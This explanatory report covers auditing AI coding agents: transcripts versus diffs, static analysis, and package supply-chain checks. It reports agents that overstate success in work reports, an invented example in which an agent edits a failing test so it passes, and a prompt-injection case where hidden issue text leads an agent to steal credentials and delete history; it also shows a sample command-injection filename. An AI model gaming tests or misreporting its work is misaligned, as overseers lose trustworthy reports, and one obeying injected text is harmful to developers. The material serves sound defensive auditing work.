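# Auditing what AI coding agents execute: static checks, adversarial tests, approval rules and execution records

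## What a coding agent does when it runs, and what an audit asks

An AI coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that works on a programming task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. A developer types a request, and the agent searches the project, edits files, installs packages, runs commands and tries again when something fails. Auditing an agent means working out from evidence what it did, whether it followed the rules and who is responsible for the result. The changed lines of code, which programmers have long read to check a colleague's work, show only a small part of what an agent did.

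### The loop

The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, builds the model's input, executes the model's requests and returns the results. Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes how Codex runs this cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a note on the working directory, and the user's request. The model then responds with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which requests one action, such as running a command, editing a file or querying a service. In Bolin's example, the tool call is `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of that file. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can then use the file's contents to choose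 the next step.

A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and each adds text to the conversation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness eventually replaces the history with a shorter version, a step developers call compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. On a long task, the agent may therefore write its closing message from a condensed history of the work.

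The harness supplies some tools, typically a shell for running commands and a file editor. Others connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to outside tools and data. A separate program, the MCP server, provides access to a resource such as a database or an issue tracker, and the harness passes the model's calls to it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of agent security, point out that this makes tool integration a supply-chain problem, because outside parties write and distribute the servers and not all of them can be trusted.

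Many harnesses run commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent can reach. The sandbox can cover fewer tools than a user expects. In Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, it covers only the built-in shell tool, and MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

The harness also keeps a transcript, its log of the model's input, output and tool calls. Claude Code writes the transcript to a plain-text file on the developer's machine. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a log that starts with the user's request, continues with rounds of work and ends with a summary. Each round contains a message from the agent, a tool call and its output.

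The execution path is the sequence of steps the run actually took, including failed attempts, retries, approvals and work handed to other agents. A log of the main conversation may not contain all of these steps. For example, when Claude Code delegates a job to a subagent (a second agent with its own prompt), the subagent runs commands on the same project, but the main conversation receives only a summary. The execution record is all the stored evidence of the path that an investigator can collect, including the transcript.

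### What the diff leaves out

An agent often delivers its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project, with a description and room for comments. Its main part is the diff, a list of the lines added and removed between the old and new versions of the files.

A diff shows only how the project's files differ between the start and end of a run. Suppose two agents deliver the same ten lines of code, but one of them also opened a file of passwords, disabled a failing test to get further, and re-enabled it before finishing. Their diffs are identical, because reading a file doesn't change its contents and re-enabling the test undid the earlier change. A diff also omits anything an agent does outside the project's files, such as sending a request over the network or deleting a row in a remote database.

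The harness's undo function does not solve this problem. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but according to Anthropic's glossary, rewinding does not reverse a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tool on that file. Rewinding also cannot undo changes to remote systems.

Ordinary runs also differ in ways that the outcome doesn't show. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) compares two runs on the same task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Claude Code reached a fix in 10 steps with no failed action. Another agent, OpenCode, took 49 steps, with repeated failures and recoveries. A reviewer might well want to examine the second run more closely, but both count as solved, so the test result doesn't distinguish them.

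Luo and colleagues measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing the agent's path. In one case that shows how this helps, an agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. Partway through, the agent wrote that its new code would still call those functions, which gave the reviewing model a specific claim to test. The reviewing model registered a function that always returns 999, ran the new code and got 1, so the new code was skipping the function.

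Coding agents produced 339 implementations of 113 programming tasks. A model then compared each implementation with a reference solution and recorded 882 problems. A reviewing model that never saw the reference solutions had to find the same problems. Given the diff and the repository, it found 23.03% of them on average. Adding the full transcript raised the average to 25.87%, but lowered the share found in two of the six combinations of coding model and review tool. The transcript's length is probably part of the reason, since the reviewing model retrieved only about 10% of its text. The share found rose to 30.35% when the transcript was first turned into a list of questions, each tied to the recorded event behind it. For the 51 problems that explained why an implementation failed its task's tests, the same method raised the share found from 22.90% to 40.40%.

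Part of the gain from the transcript could come from knowing what the user had asked for, since the transcript begins with the task description and the reviewer with only the diff did not get it. Even the best method missed about seven problems in ten. A transcript helps a reviewer much more if they know what to look for in it.

### What the agent's own summary leaves out

Developers who do not follow a run step by step tend to rely on the agent's closing message. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the agent's work these messages cover, using 5,851 real sessions with 355,942 tool calls (about 61 per session). Reports mentioned roughly one action in eleven, and someone with only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the action log. Omission alone is not a fault, since a summary that listed every file search would be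 useless, but readers can infer nothing from an action's absence. Neither figure depended on whether a person later had to correct the session, so a report that omits a lot is not a warning sign.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the accuracy of 435 agent work reports from real developer sessions against the conversation and tool records that preceded them. In 162 (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test, and they left claims unresolved where evidence was missing.

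The most common fault was overstated success, which made up 69.3% of the 339 claims in a second sample, drawn from cases where a user had challenged the agent and the agent had backed down. In one case, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist, but the same errors came back after a restart. The new code called a routine that discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The edit would have looked reasonable in a diff even though it didn't do what the agent claimed.

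Agents' reports of failure seem to deserve more trust than their reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, found nine completion reports that the transcript or the delivered files contradicted. In all nine, the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure was contradicted in this way. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that a program was complete, although the final file differed from every version the model had run.

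Pull request descriptions at first appear much more accurate in the research. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests and found a strong mismatch between description and code in only 1.7%. Among the mismatches they classified by hand, the most common type (45.4%) was a description of changes that the agent had not made. Their scoring rule is crude. It compares features such as the length of the text and the size of the change, and in validation it caught just over half of the true mismatches. Still, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found agents' descriptions generally consistent with their edits, with similarity scores slightly above those for human authors.

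The gap between 1.7% and 37.24% makes more sense given that Gong and colleagues compared the text with the diff, while Yang and colleagues compared it with the run. A description can match the diff and still be wrong about whether the code works, which tests the agent ran or what it tried first. Someone who has the transcript can check such claims, partly by machine. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares reports with transcripts, and it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, though the same team also supplied the labels.

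### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate three words that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system complied with the rules and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence for that judgement. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened and checking it against the rules. As a rough parallel, a firm that keeps its receipts is auditable even if nobody audits it, and it is accountable if an audit can establish who spent the money and whether they were allowed to.

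Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. In their running example, an office agent looks up customer records and sends an email. The record shows both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the reworded version. An auditor with only this record cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule or tried to get round it. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet to support a verdict, including protection against later changes. Theirs is a position paper, and they acknowledge that they have not yet completed a full audit of a deployed system.

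Even a full list of an agent's actions may not be enough for an auditor to judge them. Chen and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to summarise recent issues in a project and update its documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them: it reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history. Each step runs with the developer's own permissions, and the log contains a series of tool calls that look legitimate. To judge them, an auditor has to know where the instructions came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of this research by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the general point that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, so a record of what influenced a decision does not by itself show that the decision was justified.

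### An example run: adding CSV import

In an invented example, the developer of a small web service that keeps a sports club's contact list asks a coding agent to add CSV import, as described in issue 42. CSV is a plain-text table format with one row per line and commas between the fields. The agent has a shell, a file editor and an MCP connection to the team's issue tracker. The agent takes seven steps.

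1. It reads issue 42, in which a user of the service describes the file format.
2. It installs a CSV-parsing package from a public registry.
3. It writes a function, `import_contacts(filename)`, which passes the name of the uploaded file to a shell command that converts the file's character encoding.
4. It runs the project's tests. One fails, a test that expects the service to refuse contacts without an email address.
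5. It edits that test, which then passes.
6. It calls the issue tracker through MCP and posts a comment on issue 42 that the import is ready.
7. It opens a pull request with the description "Adds CSV import for contacts. All tests pass."

Each part of an audit pipeline covers a different aspect of a run like this. Static analysis searches the new function and the agent's settings for known kinds of weakness without running them. Dependency checks establish what the package is and where it came from. Adversarial unit tests, small automated tests designed to make code fail, show how the function behaves on input its author did not plan for. Checks on sequences of tool calls look for steps that are acceptable individually but together amount to a breach. An approval policy determines which actions run, which the harness refuses and which wait for a reviewer. The execution record shows what the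 agent did, which investigators of the 2026 agent incidents had to establish first.

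## Static analysis of the code and of the agent's configuration

Static analysis examines files without running them. For a coding agent, it covers both the code the agent delivers and the agent's own tools and settings, which affect how much damage a hostile input could do. An analyser checks files against a set of rules and lists its findings, each with a rule, a file and a line. Many analysers also label findings with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw. For example, CWE-78 is command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a shell command.

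### Following a filename to the shell

The function `import_contacts` from the contact-list example has this flaw. It might begin like this:

```python
def import_contacts(filename):
    command = "iconv -f latin1 -t utf-8 -o contacts.csv " + filename
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The program `iconv` converts character encodings. With `shell=True`, Python passes the whole string to the shell, which runs anything after a semicolon as a new command. If someone uploads a file named `a.csv; rm contacts.db`, the shell runs `iconv` on `a.csv` and then deletes the database `contacts.db`.

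An analyser can find the problem in four steps.

1. It parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code: a function with one parameter, an assignment that joins two strings, and a call with `shell=True`. A plain text search for `subprocess.run` would also match a comment that mentions it, while a search of the tree matches only real calls.
2. It works out the control flow, meaning which statements can run after which. These three lines simply run in order. If the function contained an `if`, the analyser would usually have to consider both branches, because it doesn't know which one a future input will trigger.
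3. It works out the data flow, meaning where each value comes from and where it goes. Here `filename` flows into `command`, and `command` flows into the call.
4. It marks sources (places where untrusted data enters), sinks (operations that are dangerous with untrusted data) and sanitisers (operations that make the data safe). It then reports every path from a source to a sink that has no sanitiser on it.

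Programmers call this method taint tracking. For the CSV function, the report would list the path from `filename` through `command` to `subprocess.run`, labeled CWE-78. Wrapping the name in `shlex.quote()`, which makes the shell read it as a single word, would break the path.

The result depends heavily on what the rules count as a source or a sanitiser. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source analyser of the same name for agents written in Python. Its sources include function parameters, model replies and incoming web requests. The analyser gives a finding in an ordinary function a starting confidence of 0.55, multiplies this by 0.20 if it detects a sanitiser, and hides findings below 0.30. Adding `shlex.quote()` to the CSV function would therefore lower the score to 0.11 and correctly hide the finding. But the list of sanitisers also includes `isinstance()`,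 which only checks a value's type, so a line confirming that `filename` is a string would hide the finding too, even though a malicious filename is also a string.

Agent Audit tracks data only within a single function. It cannot determine whether callers pass a function user input or a fixed value, so it treats every parameter as untrusted. It can also fail to track the uploaded name when one function fetches it and returns it to another. Some analysers, such as CodeQL, track data across functions.

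### How many alarms are real

Suppose 20 of a project's 1,000 functions are vulnerable. A scanner flags 60% of the vulnerable functions (its recall) and 5% of the sound ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Vulnerable | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| No alarm | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 61 alarms, about 20%, are real. This share is the scanner's precision, which equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because there are 49 times as many sound functions as vulnerable ones.

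The scanner is still useful, because a reviewer who reads the flagged functions finds a flaw in about one in five, compared with one in fifty among functions picked at random. If the scanner doesn't flag a function, the chance that the function is vulnerable falls only from 2% to about 0.9%.

If 200 of the 1,000 functions were vulnerable, the same scanner would give 120 real alarms and 40 false ones, a precision of 75%. Precision measured on a test set with many flaws is therefore a poor predictor of precision on ordinary code. The number of alarms also depends only weakly on the number of real flaws. If the project had 10 vulnerable functions instead of 20, the scanner would be expected to raise about 55 or 56 alarms instead of 61, a drop of only 9%.

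### The agent's tools, settings and stored secrets

The same method works on the agent's own software, where the untrusted input is the text the model writes. Hidden instructions in an issue or a web page can influence that text, so a tool function that passes it to a shell is exposed in much the same way as `import_contacts`. Agent Audit recognises 12 ways that common frameworks mark a function as a tool, and it gives findings inside such functions a starting confidence of 0.90.

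Settings files can be as dangerous as code and also need checking, because a harness may act on them before the agent does anything. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes vulnerabilities in Claude Code that the security firm Check Point disclosed in February 2026. A project's settings file could define hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically, and these ran at startup before the user could say whether they trusted the project. Another setting could redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the user's authentication tokens, to an attacker's server. Anthropic has fixed these flaws.

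Agent Audit reads nine MCP configuration formats and checks for problems such as servers with access to too much of the file system, servers without authentication and secrets exposed through environment variables. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a related tool that examines the server itself. It uses the server's code and tool descriptions to infer what the tools could do once connected, and suggests restrictions. Whether to trust a server, package or skill (a packaged set of instructions for an agent) also depends on where it came from.

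Agent Audit searches files for stored credentials, such as API keys and database connection strings, using more than 40 text patterns. Many matches are placeholders, so it then measures how varied the characters in each match are, using Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the string that each character makes up. A string of sixteen x's scores 0 bits per character, and a string of sixteen different characters scores 4. The tool discards low-scoring strings and lowers its confidence in matches from test and example files. Both steps remove false alarms, but they can also remove a weak password that is in use or a live key that a developer pasted into a test.

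Agent Audit has 57 rules in all. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two general-purpose analysers: Semgrep, which matches code patterns in more than 30 languages, and Bandit, which checks Python. On 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit 11, neither with any false alarms. (The Bandit figures have a gap: 11 found and 26 missed make 37, not 42.)

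The test set comes from the same team as Agent Audit, so the tool's rules may suit these samples better than other code. Ten of the 42 vulnerabilities concerned MCP configuration, and Semgrep found none of them. Without those ten, Semgrep's recall rises from 24% to 31%, still far below Agent Audit's. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a team relying on a general-purpose scanner will probably miss problems in its agents' configuration.

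Nian and colleagues, three of whom wrote *Agent Audit*, report that the tool produced 617 findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, the problem was tool misuse, which here means tool functions that accept the model's output without checking it. The findings are not confirmed exploits, and only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence band. Some may describe intended behavior, since coding agents such as OpenHands and SWE-agent have to run commands that a model wrote. The danger of running them depends partly on the agent's sandbox, which can differ between installations.

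### Flaws in agent-written code

Researchers have used similar tools to estimate how often agents introduce security flaws in real projects. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' work on security problems. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) covers pull requests that maintainers merged or closed without any comments. Neither study has a human baseline, but two others do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares agents' pull requests with those of people, and *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studies code that developers committed while using an agent.

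| Study | Sample | Analyser | Result for agents | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbi and colleagues | 675 security-related pull requests | Semgrep, before and after | 15.4% added at least one finding | None |
| Hasan and colleagues | 4,762 uncommented pull requests to Python projects | Semgrep, before and after | 98.53% made no net change | None |
| Kraishan | 8,933 pull requests by agents and people, December 2024 to July 2025 | Text patterns for eight types of flaw | 2.9% had at least one match | 4.6% |
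| Baumann and colleagues | Commits linked to almost 18,000 sessions, mostly from 2026 | Semgrep, before and after | 0.47 new findings per 1,000 lines where agents wrote over 99% of the code | 0.12 where people wrote it all |

The first three studies all use AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests up to the summer of 2025, so they are not independent of each other. The products they describe are now more than a year old.

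The figures of 15.4% and 98.53% don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Changes to security code are probably more likely to touch dangerous operations. Net change also hides flaws that cancel out. In Hasan and colleagues' sample, 9.80% of the accepted pull requests from the agent Cursor introduced CWE-770 (using resources without a limit), and the same share removed an instance of it. Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 pull requests, so the result is weak evidence about other agents.

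The two studies with a human baseline are harder to reconcile. Kraishan found a match less often in agents' pull requests than in people's, while Baumann and colleagues found almost four times as many new findings per line in code that agents wrote nearly alone as in people's code. Kraishan's comparison is affected by size, because a longer pull request has more chances to contain a match. Claude Code was the exception among the agents, with a match in 9.5% of its pull requests, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for people. Per line, Kraishan found only negligible differences between people and any of the agents.

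The gap in *SWE-chat* is between rates per line, so size does not explain it. The developers in that study had chosen to publish their sessions, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. People may also let an agent write everything in projects where they care less about security. The rate across all commits was 0.13, close to the human-only rate. If that rate is total findings divided by total lines, the commits that agents wrote nearly alone can have supplied only a few per cent of all added lines. The human-only commits may then include bulk additions such as data files, which would make people's code look safer per line than it is. The gap could still be real, but it does not establish that agents are four times as careless as people.

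Totals can also mislead when a few submissions produce most of the findings. In the 675 security-related pull requests, Semgrep reported 853 findings, and inefficient text-matching patterns (CWE-1333) made up 36.2% of them. But 289 of the 306 findings of this type came from rejected pull requests by GitHub Copilot, and Semgrep had flagged only 15 of those. The same group accounted for 92 of the 110 command injection findings, so these totals are weak evidence about coding agents in general.

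A static analyser can miscount flaws by a large factor. During development, one of Kraishan's patterns for detecting path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, also matched ordinary import statements. This inflated the count for that flaw about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected the pattern.

Two other works report figures that are easy to misread as rates for agents. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports 13,419 Semgrep findings of command injection in code from OpenAI's models and 2,243 in human code, but the samples were not agents' pull requests. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people, but this share can't be used to compare risk without knowing how much code people and AI each wrote. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*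 (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) presents a plan to run Semgrep on pull requests from people, bots and agents in the same projects, though only on those that mention a vulnerability.

Testing code with actual exploits avoids most problems with false alarms. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the code already in the project. In one setting, an agent wrote a new web application next to existing ones, and the researchers then attacked the new application, for instance with database commands hidden in the input. In the other, the researchers removed code where a real C or C++ project had a known memory-safety flaw, asked an agent to fill the gap, and ran an exploit for that flaw on the result.

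Agents wrote secure code less often when the existing code was insecure. The share of web applications that were both correct and secure fell by an average of 3.4% compared with having no neighbouring applications. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings averaged 35.4%. The agents tested on the memory-safety tasks included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so newer models have this weakness too. Warning the agents to be careful about security reduced the effect but did not remove it.

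Comparing scanner findings before and after a change is a sensible way to avoid blaming an agent for old flaws, and three of the studies above did this. But it also leaves those flaws out of the report, and the agent may copy them in later changes. A team that wants fewer new flaws therefore has a reason to scan and repair the whole project.

### Sorting alarms with a language model

When there are four false alarms for every real flaw, as in the worked example, a language model could help sort them. The model receives each finding with the surrounding code and classifies it as exploitable or not. If it keeps a false alarm, a reviewer loses some time, but if it dismisses a real flaw, reviewers might never look at that flaw again.

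Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, and the agents identified the flaw they had introduced in 69.9% of cases on average. The study did not test sorting, so this figure gives only a rough idea of the risk. If a model recognised real flaws at that rate in the worked example, it would keep about 8 of the 12 real alarms. The scanner and the model together would catch about 8 of the 20 flaws, compared with 12 for the scanner alone.

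The benefit is harder to estimate because all the code in that review was vulnerable, so the experiment did not measure how often a model dismisses false alarms. If a model dismissed 80% of them, the reviewer would have about 18 alarms to read instead of 61, and 8 would be real. That may be worthwhile for a team that would otherwise ignore the scanner, but not for one that reads every alarm. The 69.9% may also not apply to scanner findings, because each finding points to a specific line, which could help the model find the flaw or make it agree with the scanner too readily.

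A team can easily fail to notice that its model dismisses real alarms. Rabbi and colleagues faced a similar problem when they assembled their sample. A keyword search found 1,047 pull requests that might concern security, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 675 of them. Two of the researchers then labelled some of the 675 by hand. This check could find pull requests that the model should have left out, but not security work among the 372 it discarded. A team that sorts alarms with a model should therefore also read a random sample of the alarms it dismisses.

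Models can also search for flaws that no rule describes. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) proposes this for MCP servers, where the danger may be in the wording of a tool's description rather than in a recognisable piece of code. The proposed system runs a general-purpose model in a harness that lets it read a server's source code or probe a running server.

### What a scan of the files cannot decide

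Static analysis cannot scan code that is never saved to a file. The agent in the CSV example might have tested its parsing package by typing a short script straight into the Python interpreter. That script would run with the agent's permissions and leave nothing in the project to scan. Similarly, if a tool passes the model's text to Python's `eval()`, which runs a string as code, an analyser can flag the call but cannot check the code it will run, because that code does not exist yet. The source code may also not show how data moves from one tool to another during a run.

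Static analysis also can't detect errors in business logic unless someone has written the intended behaviour down as a rule the analyser can check. The contact service was supposed to refuse contacts without an email address, and the agent edited the test that checked this. Suppose the import function now accepts such contacts. Taint tracking would report nothing, because no untrusted value reaches a dangerous operation. The code is wrong only because the club wants every contact to have an email address. A developer reading the diff might notice the edited test if they knew why it was there.

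Nian and colleagues point out that checks before deployment can show that a tool lacks logging or an approval step, but cannot certify what happened in a particular run. In the CSV example, a scan of the settings could show that the harness lets the agent install packages without asking, but not which package the agent installed, whether an earlier attempt failed, or what the package's installation script did on the developer's machine.

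## Checking packages, tools and skills before use

In step 2 of the contact-list example, the agent installs a CSV-parsing package from a public registry. The largest registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and almost anyone can publish to them. Installing a package means running someone else's code, and a package can include a script that runs during installation.

Programmers call a package that a project relies on a dependency, and they use "dependency scan" loosely for several checks that answer different questions:

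- Does the package exist, and is it the one the agent meant?
- Does this version have known vulnerabilities?
- Is it malicious?
- Was it built from the source code it claims to come from?

The answers are largely independent. An honest package can have a serious flaw, and a malicious one can have no known vulnerabilities at all.

### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Usually the install command fails and the agent tries something else. But models can invent the same name repeatedly, so an attacker can register a malicious package under that name and wait for an agent or a developer to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

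*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated a study that Spracklen and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025. The earlier study collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names in 199,840 answers against the live registries. The models invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.80%, so it did not stand out as open models had in the earlier study. The lowest commercial rate had barely changed from that study, in which GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59%. The models answered without tools, so these rates may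 not apply to agents, which can search a registry before installing anything.

Checking package names is harder than it looks. Churilov's first versions gave rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they treated the names in Python's `import` statements as package names. The two can differ. For example, `import yaml` loads a package called PyYAML.

Attackers seem to have made little use of invented package names so far. Of the 2,282 names invented by the models Churilov tested, 25 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them for a package containing malware. He did not inspect the contents of 22 of the others, and researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. An attack would still be easy, because registration is free and neither registry reviews first uploads. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package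 could reach users of several companies' models.

A registry lookup stops package names that nobody has registered, which are harmless, but a name that an attacker has registered will pass. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small local models already exist on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov counted a name as invented only if it was missing from the registry when the model produced it, so his rates leave out wrong names that already existed.

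A similarity check, which counts the single-character edits between a name and known ones, can catch some of these. Of the 104 shared names, 54 were one edit away from a registered package and 81 were within two. But npm and PyPI together list about five million names, so many harmless names also closely resemble others. Comparing a new name only with popular packages and those the project already uses would probably give fewer false alarms.

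### Known vulnerabilities

An advisory is a public notice that names a package, the affected versions and usually the first fixed version. A scanner lists the project's packages, including those that other packages bring in, and checks their versions against the advisories. If an advisory covers versions below 2.4.1 and the agent installed 2.3.0, the scanner reports a match. A match doesn't prove that the project is exposed, because the project may never call the faulty code.

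Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, applied this check to 117,062 dependency changes in the AIDev pull requests. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version existed for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. In 36.8% of them, moving to it required a major-version upgrade, which can break existing code, compared with 12.9% for people.

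Agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people's introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. This comparison probably exaggerates how much more careful people were. People's pull requests added or updated about six packages each on average, compared with about one for agents, so the human sample may contain more bulk upgrades. Singla and colleagues also didn't know whether the two groups had similar tasks.

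Advisories can cover malware too. Since March 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's service for keeping dependencies up to date, has offered separate malware alerts for npm packages. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) warns that a company's private package can trigger a false alarm if it shares a name with a malicious public one. Like any advisory check, the alerts only catch problems that someone has already found.

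### New malicious releases

To find malware that nobody has reported, a reviewer or a scanner has to examine the package itself. They can read the code, starting with any installation script, or install the package in a sandbox and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. A CSV parser, for example, has no obvious reason to read credentials or contact a server during installation. A sandbox test can miss code that waits for a certain date or runs only on certain machines.

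Installation scripts matter because they can run before the agent uses the package. On October 8, 2026, attackers published a malicious npm release of the toolkit for Tensorlake, a platform that runs agents and their code in isolated environments. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the malware ran during installation, which takes place outside those environments. Researchers detected it about 11 minutes after publication.

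A waiting period, or cooldown, blocks releases younger than a set age, which gives registries time to find and remove malicious ones. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 supply-chain incidents between 2018 and 2026. Registries removed several of the malicious releases within hours, and a cooldown could have stopped most such short-lived releases before anyone installed them. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing routine updates, but not security updates (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026, most often of seven days.

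Dependabot's wait doesn't apply when an agent runs an install command, so the package manager has to enforce a minimum release age. Software developer Simon Willison lists age settings in seven package managers, including npm, pip and uv. Most have no limit unless the user sets one, but pnpm has required releases to be at least 24 hours old by default since version 11, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*.

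Waiting delays ordinary bug fixes and may shift the danger to other people. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that cooldowns work only because less careful users install a release first and get hacked. The Tensorlake case weakens this objection, since researchers can evidently find some malware within minutes of publication, but the objection is stronger for malware that nobody notices until it does damage.

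### Signatures and build provenance

A digital signature shows who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, links each signature to an identity, such as an automated build on GitHub, and records the signature in a public log. Build provenance is a signed statement of which source project and exact version a file was built from, and which system built it.

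The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades this evidence. Level 1 requires provenance to exist, level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it, and level 3 requires that service to protect its signing keys and keep builds from interfering with each other.

To check a package, a tool computes the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents), compares it with the hash in the provenance and verifies the signature. Someone also has to decide whether the named source project is the right one, because an attacker can build a malicious package from their own public project and obtain valid provenance for it.

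Provenance is most useful when an attacker steals a maintainer's account. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, from a compromised npm account. If a package normally comes from an automated build, a release uploaded another way should stand out. A malicious release would not stand out this way if the attacker had corrupted the source or the build itself.

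The link between a build and a registry can also fail. npm's Trusted Publishing lets an approved build publish a package without a stored password. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in this system that the firm Bloom Security investigated.

### Lockfiles, bills of materials and registry proxies

A lockfile records the exact version and usually the hash of every package a project installs, including indirect dependencies. Other machines then get the same files that the reviewer checked, even if a newer release has come out. However, the project doesn't get fixes until someone updates the lockfile, and a badly chosen package stays in place too. In the CSV example, the package is new to the project, so the lockfile has no entry for it until the agent creates one.

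A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a finished program. It prevents nothing by itself, but when a malicious release becomes known, a team can use it to quickly find which of its programs contain that release. The team has to regenerate the list with every build to keep it accurate. The list will usually omit a package that the agent installed on the developer's machine, ran once and removed, even though that package could have stolen a password.

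A registry proxy is a server between the agent and the public registry. If the sandbox blocks direct access to the registry, the proxy can enforce a waiting period, block known malware, restrict agents to approved packages and log every download. The team has to maintain the proxy and handle requests for packages it blocks. The proxy is also another server that an agent can reach from inside a sandbox, and a package proxy was involved in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

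The package in step 2 could be unsafe because an attacker has registered a name the model invented, the version has a published vulnerability, or someone has just hijacked a real package.

| Check | Registered invented name | Published flaw | Hour-old malicious release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Name similarity | Catches it if a known name is close | Misses it | Misses it |
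| Advisory matching | Misses it until someone reports it | Catches it | Misses it until someone reports it |
| Inspection of code and behaviour | Catches it if the harmful code is visible or runs | Usually misses it | Catches it if the harmful code is visible or runs |
| Build provenance | Misses it unless someone questions the source project | Misses it | Catches it if the attacker bypassed the usual build |
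| Waiting period | Catches it if the package is new | Misses it | Catches it if someone reports it during the wait |

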